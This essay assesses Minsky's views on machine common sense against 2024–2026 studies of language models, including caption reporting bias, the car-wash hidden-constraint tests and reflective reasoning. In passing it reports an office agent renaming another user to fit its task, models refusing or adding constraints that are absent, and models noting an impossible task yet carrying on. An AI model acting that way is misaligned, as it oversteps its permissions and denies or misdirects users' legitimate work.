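A defender of Minsky could reply that language models did not really learn common sense from ordinary text, because their training text also included the volunteers' work. The Open Mind sentences, ConceptNet and the Winograd schemas are all online, and so is the piggy bank story, along with Minsky's explanation of it. A model that explains the story correctly may be repeating his explanation.

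This is a good reason to distrust scores on old, public tests, but a much less convincing explanation of where the knowledge came from. BERT learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, neither of which was written to teach machines commonsense facts, and it still did four times as well as the baseline on the volunteers' facts. The training data for models that learn from the wider web may well include the Open Mind sentences, but a million short sentences come to perhaps ten million words, or about one in every 100,000 words of a trillion-word training set. GPT-3 also went well beyond the human collection it was imitating. West and colleagues found that a model trained on the crowd workers' statements was very bad at predicting GPT-3's, while a model trained on GPT-3's statements was much better at predicting the crowd workers'.

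GPT-3 acquired most of the everyday knowledge it showed in West and colleagues' experiment during pretraining. This counts against the other reply, that today's chatbots owe their good sense to the people who write example answers and rate responses after pretraining. The version of GPT-3 in that experiment had been through pretraining only, and so had BERT when Petroni and colleagues tested it. People gave GPT-3 examples of the kind of statement to produce, and their judgments helped select the good ones from what it wrote. This guidance helped, as the jump from 78.5% to 96.4% shows.

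### What captions leave out

Reporting bias has caused more lasting trouble for models that learn from pictures and their captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that someone who posts a photo is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. People also seldom mention what is to the left of what, what is absent, or what will happen next. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1% of captions really described a spatial relation.

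One study tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions, with different numbers of parameters and amounts of training data. Larger versions were no better at spatial relations or at telling before from after, and only slightly better at negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would require several orders of magnitude more computing.

The title overstates the evidence, since the scaling results come from one family of models. The study's newest systems date from 2024, and some did far better. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 98.5% of the spatial questions right, and OpenAI's o1 got 97% of those about before and after. Negation was still hard, with a best score of 64.7% on questions that people answered perfectly. The companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how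 much from captions commissioned to fill the gaps.

Commissioned captions do help. When Kamath and colleagues had people describe 100 photos, people mentioned what was absent in two captions under ordinary instructions and in 52 when asked to include such details. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model extra training on 26,000 examples. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4% when 39% of the examples involved counting, but only to 50.7% when about 7% did. One remedy for reporting bias in captions is therefore to ask people to write down what they would normally leave out, as Singh did for text in 2000.

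## Having the knowledge and using it

A chatbot that can explain why Mary's piggy bank is silent has the kind of knowledge Minsky wanted machines to have. But he also wanted machinery for using that knowledge, and he had definite ideas about how it should work.

### Goals, viewpoints and levels

In the 2005 draft, Minsky paired everyday facts with the reasons they matter, to show how knowledge could be linked to goals. For example, people usually go indoors when it rains because they don't like to get wet, and you should replace something you break because its owner wants it intact. Without the reason, a machine couldn't tell that the fact about rain doesn't apply to children running around in swimsuits.

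Minsky also wanted a machine to represent the same thing in several ways. "Charles gave Joan the book" can describe a book moving from one hand to another, a generous or ingratiating act, or a change in who may use the book. When one reading makes no sense, a person switches to another without starting over.

In Minsky's scheme, the reflective levels control when the machine switches methods. At the bottom, reactive processes respond to the outside world. Deliberation works on descriptions of possible future reactions, reflection on descriptions of deliberation, and self-reflection on descriptions of reflection. Minsky counted about six levels but conceded that some of the distinctions were probably unnecessary. In the 2000 essay, he added that a higher level needs knowledge of how each method tends to fail, because the type of failure suggests what to try next. For example, if achieving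 the first goal ruined the second, the machine could try them in the opposite order.

Singh tried to build such a system, EM-ONE, for his doctoral thesis. In his draft, Minsky mentions two robots in the thesis that consider questions like those children face when sharing blocks, such as what would happen if one pulled out the bottom block, or whether to help with the other's tower or knock it down. EM-ONE remained a research prototype.

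### Where neural networks belonged

Minsky doubted that neural networks could do this work, and the 2000 essay gives his reasons in the form of a chart he called the causal-diversity matrix. It sorts problems by how many causes are at work and how much effect each one has. Someone lying on a soft bed is held up by millions of tiny fibers, and removing any one of them would make no noticeable difference. Four legs hold up the bed itself, and removing one would make a very large difference. The corners of the chart look like this:

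| | Few causes | Many causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Small effects** | Easy: try everything, or recall the answer | Statistics and neural networks |
| **Large effects** | Logical reasoning | Usually intractable without a better representation |

Between the corners he placed analogy, planning and the other methods of classical AI.

Minsky expected neural networks to fail on problems outside the kind that suited them, for two reasons. The first was that causes of different kinds can interact in ways that are hard to predict. The second was that in the usual design, signals pass through the network once, from input to output, so it has no short-term memory and can't handle problems that take several steps unless another system manages it.

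Language models got around the second difficulty in a simple way. A transformer also passes signals through once for each word, but the program that manages the network, which is little more than a loop, then adds the new word to the text and runs the network again. The text serves as the short-term memory.

The first difficulty is harder to dismiss. Some everyday questions have a hidden constraint, which is an unstated condition. They are like the example of the bed's legs, because a single cause determines the right answer even when many small considerations point the other way.

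### Fifty meters to the car wash

One such question spread across social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive? In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models through a service his company sells. On the first try, 42 chose walking, usually because the distance was short and walking saves fuel. In a second set of ten runs, only five models chose driving every time.

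The models had the knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but then chose walking.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the distance and the constraint combine. They took seven models whose weights are public and calculated a score,

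*s* = ln *p*(walk) − ln *p*(drive),

which is positive when the model favors walking. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to get coffee. For coffee, the score should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash it should be negative at every distance, since walking never gets the car there.

In all seven models, the car-wash scores instead followed much the same curve as the coffee scores, only lower. Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash at 10 meters, and 4.9 still means odds of more than 100 to 1 in favor of walking. It switched to driving at 2 kilometers. Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favored driving at 100 meters, but its car-wash score, like its coffee score, still fell as the distance grew. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with (0.9 for coffee at 10 meters), so a modest effect from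 the constraint was enough to reverse it.

The models thus added the constraint to the other considerations, when it should have overruled them. This is roughly what one would expect from a neural network, given Minsky's chart. His advice about goals also looks relevant. When Li and colleagues blanked out or changed parts of the question, changes to the distance consistently pushed the models toward driving, while changes to the goal had less consistent and usually smaller effects. But adding can work well enough if the constraint has enough weight. In similar tests with prices and heavy purchases, most of the models chose correctly at every value tried.

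### Right answers for the wrong reason

To find out how common the problem was, Li and colleagues wrote a broader test of 500 prompts and gave it to 14 models. A hidden constraint applied in 142 of the prompts, and the models answered those correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They did worst when something had to be present at the destination, as in the car-wash question, averaging 61.5%. Their averages on the other kinds of constraint, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service or a tool that can't do the job, ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%.

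Even these figures can mislead, because a model can choose driving without considering the car. In Wunderlich's test, Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them causes pollution. A model that simply favored the cautious option would also do well on any test where that option was always right.

Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a very small edit. Changing "couch" to "lamp," for instance, removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. They scored each model by its selectivity,

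*S* = *p*(Active) − *p*(Removed),

where both terms are the probability of choosing the action the constraint would require, first when the constraint applies and then when the edit has removed it. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always chooses driving scores 0, as does one that always chooses walking. Here are some of the results from July 2026:

| | *p*(Active) | *p*(Removed) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
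| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it applied constraints that weren't there nearly twice as often as people did. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters. The comparison favored the raters, because Li and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which raters had largely agreed.

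By July 2026, some leading models also no longer made the original mistake. On the pairs where something had to be present, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time the constraint applied. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time.

### Is the knowledge there when the answer is wrong?

A model could answer wrongly because it failed to detect that the constraint applied, or because it detected this but the answer didn't reflect it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tried to separate these cases in two open models. They trained a simple classifier to tell whether the constraint applied, using only a model's internal numbers. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

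Next they took the model's internal numbers from a prompt that stated the constraint and inserted them while the model processed a prompt that did not. In Qwen3-14B this raised the average log-odds of the right answer from 1.4 to 7.8, which means odds rising from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B it made almost no difference, even though the classifier could detect the constraint in that model too.

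This is decent evidence that a model can contain the relevant information without using it, but it covers only two fairly small models. The classifier may also have picked up on wording, because the scenarios came from the 500-prompt test, in which the two versions of a scenario usually differ in more than the constraint.

The same paper reports that leading models became extremely overcautious when they reasoned at length, but those figures deserve little trust. Another language model graded the answers, using a prompt from the earlier work. *The Model Says Walk* reports that one such grader, which had been given the constraint, marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when the constraint no longer applied. In the overcaution figures, Claude Opus 4.6 is right at most 4% of the time when the constraint no longer applies, compared with 82% when a program read off which option the model chose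 in the 100 pairs. One listed accuracy is below zero, which is impossible.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models often fail to use what they know. The researchers wrote 1,145 tasks that couldn't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station, and added numbers that invited a calculation. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the tasks. GLM-5.1 avoided it in 27.1%, and in another 44.0% it noted the problem but went along anyway. The researchers then took cases in which four models had noted the problem but gone along, and asked about the underlying fact on its own. Each of the four models answered more than 90% of these questions correctly.

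The low scores are weak evidence about everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept the tasks that made a model fail. But the follow-up supports Minsky's distinction between having knowledge and being able to use it. It also suggests that noticing a problem and changing course are separate skills, and his reflective levels required both.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, sees such failures as signs of a deeper lack of common sense. Around the end of 2024, he and Davis argued in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later* that researchers had repeatedly hoped common sense would emerge from large amounts of data, and had been disappointed each time. Developers can fix any one mistake, but new ones keep turning up. One OpenAI model's answers implied that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth. In a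 simulated office, an AI agent that couldn't find the right colleague on the chat system renamed another user to match. Davis and Marcus predicted that agents would not work well without major progress on common sense, which might require "wholesale revisions" in how people approach AI.

Only some of these failures are narrow. In the July 2026 pairs, models missed few constraints other than those about an object's presence, but they applied absent constraints of every kind, between 19% and 28% of the time on average. Models have improved quickly, though. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 trick questions of the kind Davis and Marcus collect, and accuracy rose from 39.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 70.7% for the later GPT-5.4.

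Another reply is that people fail too. When a survey company put the car-wash question to 10,000 people, only 71.5% chose "drive," worse than seven of Wunderlich's 53 models. They were tapping one of two buttons, and many may hardly have read the question. The trained raters in Li and colleagues' study, who judged scenarios carefully, chose the required action about 96% of the time. Human common sense evidently depends on attention as well as knowledge. Minsky anticipated this in the 2005 draft, where he described someone who fails to recall a relevant fact until minutes or days later and then thinks, "How stupid of me; I knew that all along!"

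Davis and Marcus are right that new failures keep appearing, at least when researchers look for them. The claim that a wholesale revision was necessary is harder to accept, because models of the same general design improved so much within two years. None of these studies tested the models released in autumn 2026, so the error rates they report may already be out of date.

### Much cleverness

Minsky's most testable prediction, made in 2005, was that very large neural networks would never develop much cleverness unless somebody equipped them with higher reflective levels. Without those levels, he argued, they couldn't represent the concepts they needed to understand what their own numbers meant. He had already called purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well" in *Logical vs. Analogical*.

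In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version that a computer had checked line by line. A month later Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. Theorists had sought a proof since the late 1970s. This work is very clever by any ordinary standard, and the systems that produced it store what they have learned as numbers.

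Models of this general kind could prove such theorems and also tell someone to walk to the car wash, partly because a mathematical problem states its conditions, while the car-wash question leaves out the important one, that the car has to be there. Developers can also reward a model repeatedly for correct proofs, because a computer can check them. Minsky's observation that expert problems can be easier for machines than problems a child can solve still has some force.

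Minsky's defenders could point to his condition that AI have reflective levels, which today's strongest models may have gained through extra training in step-by-step reasoning. In this training, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it had trained this way began to recheck its steps and try other approaches without being programmed to.

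The working that a language model writes out fits Minsky's description well. In the 2000 essay he wrote that machines must keep records of their recent thinking so that they can reflect on the results. The written working is such a record, and the model can comment on earlier sentences as it writes new ones. It can also restate a problem as an equation or a computer program, which gives it several representations to switch between even though its weights are all numbers.

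The model has no separate part that monitors the others, since the same network produces both the attempt and the criticism. No one had to design the levels, either. People designed the reward, and the model learned to check its work from that reward and from pretraining on text in which people correct themselves. So Minsky was probably right that cleverness requires something like reflection, and wrong that engineers would have to build it in as a separate layer.

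The reflection is also unreliable. Tang found that letting models reason at length raised their scores by only about three points overall and lowered them on some kinds of question, though each kind had only five questions, so these details are uncertain. Li and colleagues tried adding instructions, such as listing the conditions a goal requires, but only one of their 12 main comparisons showed a clear gain in selectivity, and it was small. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was missing cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because it then applied constraints that weren't there about 43% of the time, up from 12%. Wu and colleagues got large improvements by telling models to check first whether a task was feasible, but all their tasks were impossible, so they couldn't tell whether the models had also started wrongly rejecting feasible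 tasks.

### Cleaning a house

Minsky's examples of what machines couldn't do included cleaning a house, which takes physical skill as well as judgment. He also pointed out how much knowledge it takes to pick up a telephone. People need about a fifth of a second to react to anything unexpected, so the hand must slow down and take the right shape before it touches the phone. Much of this knowledge is in the spinal cord and the cerebellum, where people can't examine it, let alone write it down. Text is therefore a much poorer source for it than for facts about birthday parties.

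Even so, language models can now control robots to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, had them control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but a robot that failed two times in five would be too unreliable for housework, and a simulation leaves out much of the mess of a real home.

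Specialized models do better in factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a trial. Minsky's 1990 explanation still applies, because fewer things can happen on a production line than in a home. Neither result comes close to showing that a robot can clean an unfamiliar house by itself. However, a robot can fail at housework because of weak hands, poor balance or slow reactions, so the lack of such a robot is not by itself evidence that machines lack common sense.
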